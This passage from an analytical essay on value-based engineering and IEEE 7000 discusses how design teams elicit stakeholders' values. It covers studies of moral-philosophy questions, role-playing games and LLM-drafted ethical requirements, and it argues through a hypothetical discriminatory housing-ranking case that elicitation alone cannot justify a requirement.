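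They say the team should reopen the analysis if it finds that people are using the system unethically in a way nobody anticipated, that an unexpected harm such as addiction has appeared, or that a safeguard works less well than planned. The team then takes the new value back to the ranking stage or adds it when next defining requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE likewise allow an organisation to repeat the analysis when a running system causes ethical problems, and to apply it when modifying an older system.

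Most of these triggers occur only after something has gone wrong. A team can add earlier ones, such as entry into a new country, a change in the law or a supplier's new terms. If the company that hosts the clinic's chat service replaces the AI model, patients may get different answers even though the clinic has not changed its own software. Spiekermann and Winkler would make a permanent member of the team, such as the product manager, responsible for noticing such changes, because a consultant may leave after the first release. In the clothes shop, that person should reopen the analysis if the marketing department asks for the location data, since the customers shared it to get help from the staff.

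## Asking stakeholders what matters to them

People rarely have a list of their values ready, so asking for one yields little. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) names three obstacles that arise even with ordinary requirements: people forget things, feel social pressure, and struggle to put what they want into words. In value-based engineering, the team therefore asks stakeholders what the system might do to them and to others, then infers the values behind their answers.

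### Three questions and sometimes a fourth

The team and the stakeholder representatives start from the concept of operations, imagine the system in wide use, and answer three questions that Spiekermann and Winkler take from moral philosophy.

The question about consequences comes from utilitarianism. The team asks stakeholders which human, social, economic or other values the system would affect, for better or worse. A utilitarian would then weigh the benefits against the harms, but at this stage the team only collects them. For the clinic's chat service, a patient might say she could get advice at night, and a doctor might worry that patients will arrive with a wrong diagnosis in mind.

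The question about character, which comes from virtue ethics, is how the system might, in the long run, change the character of the people it affects. Nurses who read summaries of chats all day might lose the habit of listening, while patients who prepare their questions in advance might become more candid.

The question about duty comes from Kant, who held that people should act only on maxims, or personal rules, that they could want everyone to follow. Spiekermann and Winkler ask members of the project team to name any of their own maxims that the system affects and that they consider important enough to preserve in society. They want stakeholders to answer this question too. A nurse might reply that nobody should learn of a cancer diagnosis from a machine.

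If the system will be used in a culture whose ethical outlook goes beyond these three theories, the standard encourages asking a fourth question based on that culture's philosophical or spiritual tradition. For a care robot in a place with a strong Confucian tradition, a team might ask how the robot would change what grown children do for their parents.

The philosophy is meant to address critics' objection that value sensitive design relies on open-ended questioning, which cannot distinguish morally important values from stakeholders' mere preferences. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann examined whether the three theories could provide a basis for this distinction, using the ethical analyses of the 71 students who also drew up roadmaps.

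### From a remark to a value

The students wrote down 1,471 effects of the three products, and coders labeled them by the value affected and whether the product would help or harm it. If a student wrote that the smart teddy bear might share data for unwanted purposes, for example, the coders would label the remark "privacy" and give it a negative sign. They then sorted the values into three groups. Instrumental values are useful for achieving something else, as transparency helps people judge whether to trust a service. Intrinsic values, such as health and freedom, are good in themselves. Virtues are good character traits, such as patience. The coders set aside remarks that described only emotions or abilities, which left 1,264 value ideas.

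A team at the clinic could process its own stakeholders' remarks in much the same way:

| Remark | Value and direction | What is it good for? | Core value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My employer might find out what I asked." | Confidentiality, harmed | Keeping personal matters personal | Privacy |
| "I don't want anyone selling my chats." | Control over data, harmed | Keeping personal matters personal | Privacy |
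| "I could ask at two in the morning." | Availability, supported | Getting help in time | Health |
| "It sounds so sure that I might not call the nurse." | Accuracy or human contact, harmed | Depends on what the patient meant | Health or human contact |

The last column shows the result of clustering. The core values are usually intrinsic, and the more specific concerns become their value qualities. Clustering can take considerable work. In the telemedicine case, students named 54 different values that the service could harm and 63 that it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler expect a company to end up with about ten clusters, sometimes more.

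Labelling requires judgement and can change the meaning of what a person said. In their codebook, Bednar and Spiekermann define "accuracy" as support for correct decisions and note that participants sometimes called this "reliability". The coders may well have understood them correctly, but a doctor who reads "accuracy" in the register will not know that someone asked for a service they could rely on. Two coders working independently agreed fairly well on a first sample of ideas about the teddy bear and the courier app (a kappa of 0.74 and 0.78) and less well on the full set. For telemedicine, the coders refined the codebook until they agreed completely, so there is no independent measure of agreement.

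Researchers who code anonymous worksheets have to guess what people meant, but a company can ask its stakeholders. The patient who might not call the nurse may fear a wrong answer, or she may like talking to the nurse. These concerns lead to different requirements, and one more question can establish which she meant. The original remark is also worth keeping in the value register, next to the label.

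### What each theory contributed

Bednar and Spiekermann counted both how many value ideas each question produced and how many different values those ideas contained:

| | Consequences | Character | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value ideas | 583 | 386 | 295 |
| Distinct values | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| Most common kind | Instrumental values (47.3%) | Virtues (66.3%) | Intrinsic values (56.9%) |
| Typical examples | Health, privacy, productivity | Couriers' reliability, children's kindness | Equality, freedom, human contact |

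Even a team short of time should probably ask about more than consequences. The question about consequences produced nearly twice as many ideas as the one about duty but only four more distinct values, because many students named the same ones. Each value came up about 7.5 times under consequences and 4 times under duty. Across all three questions the coders found 113 values, and a team that asked only one of them would have missed at least 34 values.

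The clearest difference is between consequences and character. Only about 6 per cent of the value ideas students had when thinking about consequences were virtues, while thinking about character led them to 44 of the 47 virtues in the whole data set. They wrote, for example, that a child might lose courage because a digital companion is always there, and that video sessions might make doctors more considerate. A question about virtues is expected to produce virtues, but the result matters in practice because the students did not find these virtues by thinking harder about harms and benefits.

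The case for the duty question is weaker, because most of the value ideas under it repeated earlier ones. More than half of the participants answered it with privacy, whichever product they were analysing. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that people were mechanically repeating what they read in the press, and warn that people could likewise mistake profit or growth for a moral duty merely because companies treat it as normal. But some repetition was also to be expected, because they had put the duty question last so that participants would reconsider their earlier values and stress the most important ones. It is therefore impossible to tell from the counts alone whether participants repeated a value out of conviction or habit.

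The fixed order also means that students may have written less about duty because they were tired. Two pilot studies suggest that tiredness is not the whole explanation. In one, participants answered the duty question second and still produced the fewest ideas for it. In the other, different groups answered different questions, and consequences again produced the most ideas, followed by character and then duty. Bednar and Spiekermann give no figures for either pilot, and neither pilot shows whether using three theories yields more distinct values than asking the same question three times.

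Individual values far outnumbered social ones under all three questions. Even under the character question, students named more virtues that mainly concern the person who has them, such as courage, than virtues that concern other people, such as empathy. Classical virtue ethics did not correct the individualism of modern moral thinking here, although the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre has argued that it can. A fourth question from a tradition that puts relationships first might bring out more social values. Bednar and Spiekermann did not try one, and they mention Confucianism and Buddhism among the traditions they left out.

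The theories also did not do what critics of value sensitive design had asked for. The final list of values includes convenience, simplicity and comfort, which look much like ordinary preferences. The three questions widen the search for values, but someone still has to decide which of them carry moral weight.

### Lists of values and when to use them

The easiest alternative to asking people is to use a ready-made list of values. Bednar and Spiekermann compared their results with a 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who had found 11 values shared by 84 policy documents on AI. The students' analyses covered all 11 for each product, except that nobody mentioned the environment in the telemedicine case or transparency in the teddy bear case. The students also found much that is not on the list, such as the relationship between parent and child.

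The exceptions in this comparison support using lists, although the comparison is usually cited as an argument against them. A talking toy that may pass on what a child says to it obviously calls for transparency, yet 24 people who spent hours on the toy's ethics did not think of transparency. Someone with the list would have quickly noticed the omission.

The list a team chooses affects what it will find. *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems* (Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2023) compared five guidelines on 22 principles. The guidelines were the European Union's draft AI Act and documents from IEEE, the Japanese government, UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Only accountability, security and transparency had clear definitions and recommendations in all five. The OECD's document did not cover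 human oversight, Japan's did not cover explainability, and only the draft AI Act covered accuracy. The guidelines also defined similar ideas differently.

Spiekermann and Winkler worry that a list of values "primes" people by directing their attention to its entries. The clothes shop exercise cannot show this, but it is plausible. The 2022 results suggest, however, that withholding the list solves only part of the problem. The researchers' template contained no list of values, and students still repeatedly named privacy and health for all three products. They could have absorbed these values from public debate, or the values could be relevant to all three products.

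It is sensible to ask stakeholders what matters to them before introducing the list, as value-based engineering prescribes. This order prevents the list from priming their answers, if lists do have that effect, and does no harm if they don't. Starting with a list is still much better than doing no ethical analysis at all.

### Interviews, workshops and user stories

In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) list interviews, workshops, scenarios, prototype demonstrations and user stories as techniques that teams can adapt for ethical requirements. They suggest asking users, business owners, the people whom the data describe, data suppliers, operators, advocacy groups and concerned members of the public. They found that in practice projects either omit ethical requirements or state them only as high-level objectives.

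Interviews are useful because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions, such as what a patient meant by a remark about a nurse, and can learn details that no outsider would guess. But an interview depends on what one person remembers and is willing to say. A workshop brings disagreements into the open, since a doctor and a patient can hear each other's reasons, but some participants will go along with the group. A prototype gives people something definite to react to, though they may comment on details such as the buttons and never ask whether the service should exist.

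A user story is a short statement of what someone in a given role wants and why, such as "As a patient, I want to know who will read my chat, so that I can decide what to write." Developers already plan their work with such stories, so they can use an ethical concern written in this form directly. Teams can write these stories with ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards on AI ethics in eight themes. Each card explains why a topic matters, recommends actions and gives an example.

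But ECCOLA is also a list, and a team that uses the deck will mostly find what is on the cards. The format is also risky because a developer who has never spoken to a patient can write "As a patient, I want …", and the result looks exactly like a story that came from one. Evidence on such tools is often about whether people like them. For example, Cerqueira and colleagues surveyed 40 computing students about a similar deck of 26 cards, and the students found it practical and effective for raising awareness. These opinions don't show how many concerns the cards would help a team find.

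### Watching people decide

All of these methods rely on what people say about themselves, which may differ from what they do. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti tried to avoid this problem with a role-playing game. They also object to fixed categories of value, because they think values take shape in particular situations and in the stories people tell about them.

Ten people aged 21 to 66, split into two groups, played themselves in a game about an online scam. A researcher led them through eight scenarios about digital privacy and a final one that resolved the plot. In one scenario, a concierge asks for help setting up an email account and a safe password. The players can help properly, help in a hurry or refuse, without knowing that he has useful information. The players kept diaries of their decisions and afterwards compared the game with their own lives in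 a group discussion.

The game revealed things an interview could easily have missed. Players who had described themselves as cautious took risks and noticed the contradiction only later. One player knew that sharing an email address was unwise but gave in to group pressure. Another refused to report the scam to the police because an institution had neglected them before. This last finding is useful to designers because a service that tells victims to "contact the authorities" would not help this person.

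De Ninno and colleagues gave the diaries, notes and discussions to ChatGPT-4o, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text), and told it to work as an anthropologist. For each player, it wrote a narrative "moral profile" that described tensions and changes of mind instead of listing values. A few days after the game, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether they would scan a code on a café flyer to get a discount. With the profiles, the model correctly predicted 81 per cent of the answers. A version without the anthropological material predicted 68 per cent, and one that had only the tables of data predicted 51 per cent, about the same as chance.

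The difference between 81 and 68 per cent is 13 answers out of 100, from only ten people. Always guessing the more common answer would be a tougher benchmark than a coin toss. If most players declined most of the risky offers, always predicting "no" would have scored well without any profile, but De Ninno and colleagues do not report how that rule would have done. The model predicted only 6 of the 10 answers given by a former law enforcement officer who seemed confident about privacy but often left decisions to the group. Those answers included scanning an unverified code outside a bar.

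Games can also distort behaviour. One player shared an email address partly to see what would happen next in the story, a motive people are unlikely to have in a bank's app. The sessions took about one and a half to two hours, not counting the discussion, the analysis and the scenario design. De Ninno and colleagues did not derive any system requirements from the profiles. For now, a game seems most useful where people's words and actions are likely to differ and a wrong guess would be harmful, as with consent to the use of health data.

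### A language model as ethics advocate

Interviews, workshops and games take time, whereas a language model can write a page of ethical requirements in seconds. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed compared such a page with a short interview for two real projects: an app that translates short videos of Saudi Sign Language into text, and a web application that detects fake reviews in Arabic.

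For each project, they interviewed one researcher who had worked on the system, for 35 and 30 minutes. Using 12 ECCOLA cards on transparency, fairness and data, they obtained 13 requirements for the app and 8 for the review detector. They then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a description of each system in two set-ups. The simpler one used a single prompt. In the other, four copies of the model played different roles. A "requirements engineer" wrote a draft, a "quality inspector" looked for vague wording, an "ethics advocate" criticised the content, and a "documentation assistant" wrote the final version. They limited the criticism to two rounds because the model tended to keep adding requirements.

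| | Sign-language app | Review detector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements from the interview | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Of these, matched by the single prompt | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Of these, matched by the four agents | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Relevant requirements that only the single prompt added | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Relevant requirements that only the four agents added | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Both set-ups therefore recovered two thirds of the interview requirements. Yamani and colleagues instead conclude that the agents did better, with 81 per cent against 75 per cent, but these figures mix two kinds of count. The agents wrote 30 requirements that matched something in the interviews and missed 7 interview requirements, and 30 divided by 37 is 81 per cent. Several of the 30 matched the same interview requirement, so a model can raise this score by repeating itself.

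The agents' main advantage was that they added a plan for responding to incidents, a way for users to opt out, and tests of whether the app works equally well for different groups. They also turned vague statements into figures, such as a 72-hour limit for answering an appeal against a wrongly flagged review. A tester can check such a limit, but no stakeholder had asked for 72 hours, and a shop that loses sales every day might want 24 hours. In some places the agents instead left a marked blank for people to fill in, which is more honest than making up a figure.

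The requirements the models missed are at least as informative. Neither set-up produced the requirement that everyone who took part in data collection for the sign-language app must sign a consent form. The agents also did not require that users be told the app would send their videos to the cloud. For the review detector, neither came up with the interviewee's rule, drawn from working with the material, that the system should ignore an expression if it means different things in different Arabic dialects.

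The results also varied between runs. In one run, the single prompt led the model to require training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, a very useful requirement for software that reads signs from video. When Yamani and colleagues repeated the prompt with a different random seed, the requirement did not reliably reappear, and the agents never raised it in the run the researchers analysed. The researchers analysed only one run per set-up and project, so a second run might have changed any of the totals.

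A deeper problem with the benchmark is that the people interviewed had helped to develop the systems. No deaf person spoke about the sign-language app, and no shop owner or reviewer spoke about the detector. So the experiment measured how well a model reproduces the concerns of developers, who are the easiest stakeholders for a company to reach.

### Newer evidence on models as drafters and judges

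Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may draft better. Research from 2026 supports using models for drafts, but some weaknesses persist. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), five models produced 84 security requirements for a cyber range, a simulated network for security training. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 27, and five experts rated each one. The experts judged the requirement necessary in 98.5 per cent of ratings, but they found it clear how to test the requirement in only 44.4 per cent. Security is a well-documented field, so models would probably do worse on an unusual ethical question.

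Because the five models overlap, a company that asks several models in order to imitate a varied group of stakeholders will get much of the same answer again. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) reports that Quattrocchi and colleagues found a related problem when they compared user stories from several models with stories by human authors. The models matched people in coverage and style but were less creative and less diverse, whatever their size. This is a serious weakness for elicitation, because critics and minorities are invited to raise what the majority would not think of.

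A company also can't safely leave the checking to another model. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) compared models' judgements of requirements with experts' judgements and found that newer models do not consistently judge better than older ones, and that their verdicts vary. Adjusting the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did not reliably help. The study recommends that people make the final decision.

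### Can a draft by a model count as a stakeholder's voice?

Whether a requirement reworded by a model is still the stakeholder's depends on where the content came from and whether the stakeholder can correct it. If a patient writes a clumsy sentence about her chats, lets a model rephrase it and approves the result, the requirement is still hers. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* proposes this kind of help, and *Adapt the Object to the Subject* cites results by Mircea and colleagues in which such revisions were clearer, more readable and closer to what the stakeholders wanted.

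A model can also search real conversations for needs that people implied but never stated. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a trial of this at the company eSentire, where two of the company's experts evaluated the suggestions, partly by whether the proposed automation would save time. That is a reasonable test for office software, but for an ethical value the team would have to go back to the speakers, because only they can say whether they hold the value the model inferred.

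*SEED-SET* (2026), a method for testing the ethics of whole systems, involves stakeholders less directly. They state their criteria, and a model then decides on their behalf which of two outcomes fits those criteria better. The method uses a model because it needs many comparisons, and unbiased experts are scarce and expensive. The researchers checked the reliability of the model's judgments by varying the model and its temperature. Such checks can show that the judgments are stable, but not that they match what the stakeholders would have said. A team could check this by having stakeholders judge a sample of the same pairs, particularly ones that their stated criteria do not clearly settle.

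Simulated stakeholders are the extreme case, in which a model plays "an uninsured patient" and no such patient is involved. The model may well produce true statements about uninsured patients, since many have written about their experiences. But taking part in a design also means being able to object, change one's mind and refuse a compromise. If the simulated patient accepts a compromise, no actual patient has agreed to it. Yamani and colleagues warn of a related danger they call ethics-washing, in which a company could generate ethical requirements to satisfy regulators or customers without ever talking to the people affected.

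Human stand-ins and models that simulate patients both produce guesses about what patients would say, and neither can represent them. Students played the patients in the telemedicine case, and a student with good insurance may describe being turned away less accurately than a model that has processed thousands of accounts of it. Guesses from either source are useful for preparing an interview, but the team should keep them to itself until the patients have spoken, since a polished draft could prime the patients just as a list of values could.

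The team can show the difference in the value register by recording whether each entry came from a named group of stakeholders, the team's own analysis, the law, or a model. In the run that mentioned niqabs, the model suggested at least 50 training videos of women who wear them. A team could enter this as a model's suggestion and then ask women who sign in a niqab whether 50 would be enough, and whether they would agree to be filmed at all.

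## Whether stakeholders' values can justify a requirement

Recording who raised a value does not establish whether the system should serve it. Suppose a housing association wants an AI system to rank applicants for its flats, and its team carefully interviews the current residents. Most of them sincerely want to keep out a religious minority whose members have begun to apply. They understand what they are asking for, and they give the same answers a month later. The coders label the remarks "community" and add "a shared way of life" as a value quality. The team then writes a requirement that the system rank applicants higher if they resemble the residents. A tester could check this requirement and an auditor could trace it back to the interviews, but it would still require the system to discriminate.

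Behind this case is an argument against relying on elicitation alone:

1. Elicitation, done well, shows what people value.
2. People can value things that are wrong or not worth protecting.
3. A team has good reason to adopt a requirement only if what it serves is worth protecting.
4. So elicitation alone cannot justify a requirement.

When the clinic's patients ask that nobody sell their chats, the team still has a good reason to comply. But that reason relies on the moral assumption that people should have a say over what happens to their medical information. Hardly anyone disputes this, so the team may not notice the assumption. The residents' wish also needs an assumption, that people should have a say over their neighbours' religion, but few would accept it once they saw it written down.

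### Three claims about elicitation

People who defend elicitation may be making any of three claims, and they can easily offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

The most modest claim is that people can discover harms by eliciting stakeholders' values. If the association had also interviewed applicants from the minority, it might have learned that a low rank would leave some families in temporary housing for another year. Whether that is true does not depend on anyone's moral theory, and an engineer working alone could also find it out.

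A stronger claim is that elicitation makes a decision legitimate, meaning that the people affected have reason to accept it, even if they wanted something else, because they had a fair say. Whether it does depends on who took part and on what terms, so interviews with residents do not make the ranking legitimate to the applicants.

The argument above contradicts the most ambitious claim, that elicitation shows what is right. Legitimacy and rightness don't always go together, since a fair vote can approve a bad rule and an official who consults nobody can write a good one. In the roadmap experiment, students found many adverse effects, which is some evidence that asking about harms uncovers them. Their results are not evidence for or against the other two claims.

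### The missing theory

In 2011, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that value sensitive design offers no method for distinguishing "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims", a line that Jacobs and Huldtgren quote in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018). She also warned that designers who treat stakeholders' views as their moral input confuse facts with values. Critics call this the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what ought to be from what is.

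Jacobs and Huldtgren apply the point to values that everyone shares. In 2013 Friedman and colleagues cited psychology and anthropology to argue that people everywhere hold certain values and that this can guide design. Jacobs and Huldtgren do not dispute the data, but reply that it cannot show whether people should hold those values. The housing association could not justify its requirement by interviewing people in more towns, even if every town agreed.

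The founders of value sensitive design accept in *Value Sensitive Design* that "is" does not imply "ought", and add that values depend substantively on people's interests and desires within a culture. This does not settle the hard case, because the residents' desires within their culture are what is in dispute. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, the founders decline to adopt one ethical theory because they consider moral discourse "rife with disagreement". They were once certain that some universal values exist, but now give no definitive answer.

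This restraint lets teams with different convictions use the approach, but it gives them no stated ground for refusing the residents. A decent team would refuse anyway, using its own moral judgement. Alan Borning, a long-standing co-author of Friedman's, and Michael Muller warned in 2012 that practitioners can hide such judgements behind an impersonal voice and so claim more authority than they have.

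### Doubts about moral intuition

In *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, Umbrello (2018) doubts that interviews even reliably show what people value. He relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that people usually reach a moral judgement at once and look for reasons afterwards. Such judgements are prone to bias, especially about new and controversial technology. Umbrello also cites Klein's argument that humans never acquired intuitions suited to complex machines, where cause and effect are hard to see. Klein's remedy is to imagine the technology as a person. This would work well for the flats, since many people who see nothing wrong with a ranking score would object to a clerk who sorted the applications by religion.

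Umbrello considers objective foundations for values unnecessary and wants designers to use tests that reduce bias. His example is a test by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. People who oppose a treatment that would raise intelligence imagine that a chemical is about to lower it and that the treatment would cancel the loss. Most would presumably then accept the treatment. Next, they imagine that the chemical's effect wears off, leaving everyone more intelligent than before. Anyone who would not undo the treatment at that point should ask whether they originally objected only to change.

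A test like this could help some residents. Someone who opposes any change in the neighbourhood may realise, on reflection, that religion has little to do with it. But another resident could pass every such test and still want the minority kept out. Removing bias brings the team closer to what people really value, but it doesn't show whether they should value it. Umbrello admits that designers are at least as prone to bias as other stakeholders and may struggle to apply the tests to themselves. A judgement also isn't wrong just because it came before its reasons, since many people would condemn the ranking as quickly as the residents endorse it.

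### Adding an ethical theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren want the team to name an ethical theory at the start and use it to justify its choices. They advise against applying a grand principle such as "maximise well-being" directly, because it is too abstract to settle a particular design. They also find it insufficient to reason only by comparison with earlier, clear cases, because someone needs a principle to decide which similarities matter. They recommend a mid-level theory, which consists of several principles for one field. The best-known example is Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's set of principles for medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Each principle holds unless it conflicts with one that is at least as strong. The team makes the principles specific by stating who must do what, to whom, when and by what means, and then weighs any that still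 conflict.

For the flats, justice would become something like "no applicant ranks lower because of religion". The team then has a stated reason for refusing the residents, which the residents can dispute.

Jacobs and Huldtgren expect mid-level principles to suit mixed teams, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can both endorse respect for autonomy while disagreeing about its foundation. They quote the philosopher James Sterba's view that traditional theories, at least in their most defensible versions, no longer differ in their practical requirements. But philosophers may arrive at those versions by revising a theory whenever its practical conclusions look wrong. If so, some of the agreement comes from the revisions, and the judgements that prompted them still need a justification.

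A more practical worry is that the team picks the theory. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a structured review, notes that Jacobs and Huldtgren do not advance a particular one. They name three candidates and let designers choose, so a company could adopt whichever theory permits the product it has already planned. They respond that the choice must be grounded in the ethical literature and suit the field, which makes a self-serving choice easier to spot but does not rule it out. The flats are an easy case because all three theories would presumably condemn the ranking. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* commits to one of the three, the capability approach, which judges arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be.

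In *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design*, Umbrello objects to rule-based theories in general. He thinks they handle typical cases but fail on unusual ones, which new technologies keep producing, and he wants designers to extend their moral concepts through imagination and metaphor. His objection is reasonable for a talking teddy bear, which has few precedents, but weaker for the flats, because discrimination against a minority is a very typical moral case.

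### Using three theories at once

Value-based engineering draws its questions from three theories, so it arguably doesn't depend on any one of them. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann argue that the theories can make up for one another's weaknesses. Someone who considers only consequences can justify harming a few people to benefit many, as when the contentment of many residents outweighs the harm to a few rejected families. Duty ethics is also open to abuse. At his trial in Jerusalem, Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, said he did not feel guilty because he had followed Kantian principles. Bednar and Spiekermann argue that he erred by embracing an evil principle without considering what would happen if everyone applied it. Virtue ethics is weak in that it gives little definite guidance on particular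 actions.

The difficulty is that the method uses these theories to question people but not to judge their answers. When the team asks a resident which of her maxims everyone should follow, she can reply that every community should live among its own kind. She may mean it, and may accept that other communities would then exclude her. Kant also demanded respect for every person as an end, which her maxim plainly violates, but the method leaves it to someone on the team to make that argument.

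The theories could be more useful if the team reasoned with them. If the ranking is wrong under all three, the team's conclusion doesn't depend on a single disputed theory. If the theories conflict, the team needs a further reason to follow one of them.

All three theories come from Western philosophy, and Spiekermann and Winkler respond to the charge that this biases the result. They say virtue ethics, at this level of abstraction, exists in most traditions. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom has a counterpart in the Confucian *junzi*, and the Buddhist idea of *sīla* also concerns a character that upholds proper conduct. Every culture has duties too, and stakeholders can name their own. The fourth question, from a local tradition, is meant to cover what the other three miss.

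This reply is stronger on the content of the answers than on how the questions frame them. The questions about character and duty start from an individual's character or maxims, so someone who thinks first of what a family or village owes its members has to recast that thought in individual terms. The results from Vienna, where values that concern individuals far outnumbered social ones, are consistent with such a bias. But all the participants studied at the same Austrian university, so their upbringing could explain the pattern equally well. Researchers could separate the two influences by asking people in Vienna and Seoul both the Western questions and, say, a Confucian one.

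How much a bias matters depends on how the team uses the theories. If the theories only prompt ideas, the harm is that some concerns go unnoticed, and a fourth question is a sensible remedy. The bias does more harm if the team uses the theories to overrule people, who may have no reason to accept those grounds. Adding a local tradition does not guarantee a better answer, though, since the residents may well cite one to support exclusion.

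### Values that people perceive

Value-based engineering's account of what values are and how people know them offers a more radical reply. It draws on Max Scheler, who held that the values people sense through feeling are objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* explains that, on his view, we "see" the beauty of a painting just as we see its colours. Spiekermann and Winkler compare values to geometric principles, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. They write that the value of privacy exists, and customers can feel its attraction, even if a chief executive considers privacy outdated.

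If Scheler is right, interviews yield evidence of what is valuable as well as facts about people's minds. A patient who feels the value of privacy is like a witness reporting something real. One nurse may notice a value that everyone else has missed, so the number of people who mention it is not decisive. Elicitation could then help to show what is right, though what people value could still differ from what is valuable, just as how things look can differ from how they are.

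Scheler also had grounds for condemning the residents. He held that some kinds of value rank above others everywhere and that every person has absolute value, though he accepted that the same object can have different values in different cultures, as a cow does for a Hindu and for a rancher. He thought that hate degrades the value of its object and that acts of hate towards a person are evil. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Max Scheler*, he called it a "disorder of the heart" to prefer a lower value to a higher one, or a disvalue to a value.

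It is hard to tell a disordered heart from a sound one. The residents feel drawn to their community and repelled by the newcomers, and to them this may feel just like perceiving a value. If the team consults more feelings, it runs into the same problem. If it argues instead that all persons have equal worth, that argument justifies the refusal without the feeling. Scheler's ethics has no equivalent of the proofs that settle disputes in geometry. His own feelings were unreliable too. In 1915 he celebrated Germany's part in the First World War in *The Genius of War and the German War*, though he later spoke out against fascism.

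The philosopher Stefan Fischer makes a related point against nonnaturalism, the view that moral thought and talk involve things that are not part of the natural world. A central argument for this view starts from what moral experience is like, and Fischer contends that nonnaturalism is indefensible if it rests on that argument alone. Scheler's case relies heavily on descriptions of experience, so it probably needs other support too.

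The hard case casts doubt on the claim that feeling alone tells a team which things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. None of this refutes the idea that some things are, and many people who have never heard of Scheler would say that the ranking would stay wrong even if everybody approved of it.

### Letting a fair procedure decide

Another way to close the gap is to say that values have authority because of how people arrive at them. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. The residents' preference fails this test because the excluded applicants would have no reason to agree to it. Value-based engineering also uses Habermas's ideal of a fair discussion to guide how it runs its meetings.

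Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, defend a procedural view based on the economist Amartya Sen's version of the capability approach. They think it paternalistic for designers or theorists to choose values from a ready-made list, and want as many interested stakeholders as possible to choose them through public debate. Their example is a drone that carried medical supplies and blood samples between the Peruvian city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea. The drone served health, which would be on anyone's list, but the villagers might have preferred roads and bridges. Cenci and Cawthorne also imagine that 80 per cent of local people depend on the boats the drone would replace, so it could leave most of them without a living. Designers could not learn this from a list of universal values, and the people affected have an obvious claim to be part of the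 decision.

For the flats, the outcome depends on who takes part. A fair debate among the residents alone would end in exclusion. To avoid this, the association has to include the applicants and give their interests equal weight, but the residents may reject that. The procedure therefore assumes that everyone affected has equal moral standing, and it cannot justify that assumption itself. I see this more as a limit on the procedural view than a refutation, since equal standing is easier to defend than a full theory of the good.

 

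Actual meetings also fall short of the ideal. Cenci and Cawthorne cite a review by Winkler and Spiekermann, which found that many value sensitive design studies do not identify their stakeholders accurately. Even a well-run meeting may end in disagreement. A majority vote would then give the losing side some reason to accept the outcome, but it would not show that the outcome was right.

### Human rights as an outer limit

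Besides relying on feeling and discussion, a team using value-based engineering checks its priorities against the law and international human rights agreements, which Spiekermann and Winkler call the "outermost boundary condition" for corporate action. Because those agreements forbid religious discrimination, they rule out the ranking, and the team doesn't have to prove that Scheler was right or persuade the residents.

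Cenci and Cawthorne report that Alasdair MacIntyre objected to a similar list, the United Nations' development goals, because the organisation gives no philosophical reason why everyone should endorse them. The same question arises for human rights. A company can reasonably answer that it need not settle the foundations of rights before respecting them, and that several of the theories above support a ban on discrimination. But it is then relying on those theories, or on the legitimacy of the treaties, rather than on what its stakeholders said.

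A limit set by human rights agreements also leaves most design decisions open. Spiekermann and Winkler point out that beauty, human control and transparency matter in technology, although human rights do not establish them. The agreements rule out sorting housing applicants by religion, but they give little help in deciding whether a family with a long commute should rank above one in a damp flat.

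### The method without Scheler

Someone who rejects Scheler's realism, the view that values exist independently of people, can keep most of value-based engineering. Interviews still uncover harms, and the register still connects a consent screen to the concern behind it. "Core value" and "value quality" can still name a general concern and its particular forms. A company can also follow IEEE 7000 without taking a position on realism.

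The authority of the expert who analyses the values is harder to justify. In the telemedicine case, the team identified core values by counting how often they came up. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequent values can overshadow more essential ones, and advise experts to judge for themselves which values are central, then confirm this with the stakeholder representatives. A follower of Scheler believes that a trained expert may perceive values that others miss. Without that belief, the expert has an informed opinion and should give the others reasons for it. The claim that some values are naturally higher than others also loses its support, unless someone can defend the order on other grounds.

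A team can supply the missing reasons without agreeing on a metaethics. It could add a column to the value register for why each core value deserves protection and who holds that view. For the clinic's privacy entry, the reason might be "patients should control who learns about their health". For the flats, it would have to be "residents may choose their neighbours by religion", and an executive would have to sign that statement.

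## Ranking values and dealing with conflicts between them

A team can have good reasons to protect two values and still have to choose between them. If the clinic's chat service kept every chat, nurses could search for patients whose questions suggest a worsening illness, but any stored chat could leak. The clinic has to decide how much privacy to give up for health, or find a design that protects both.

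### How IEEE 7000 produces an order

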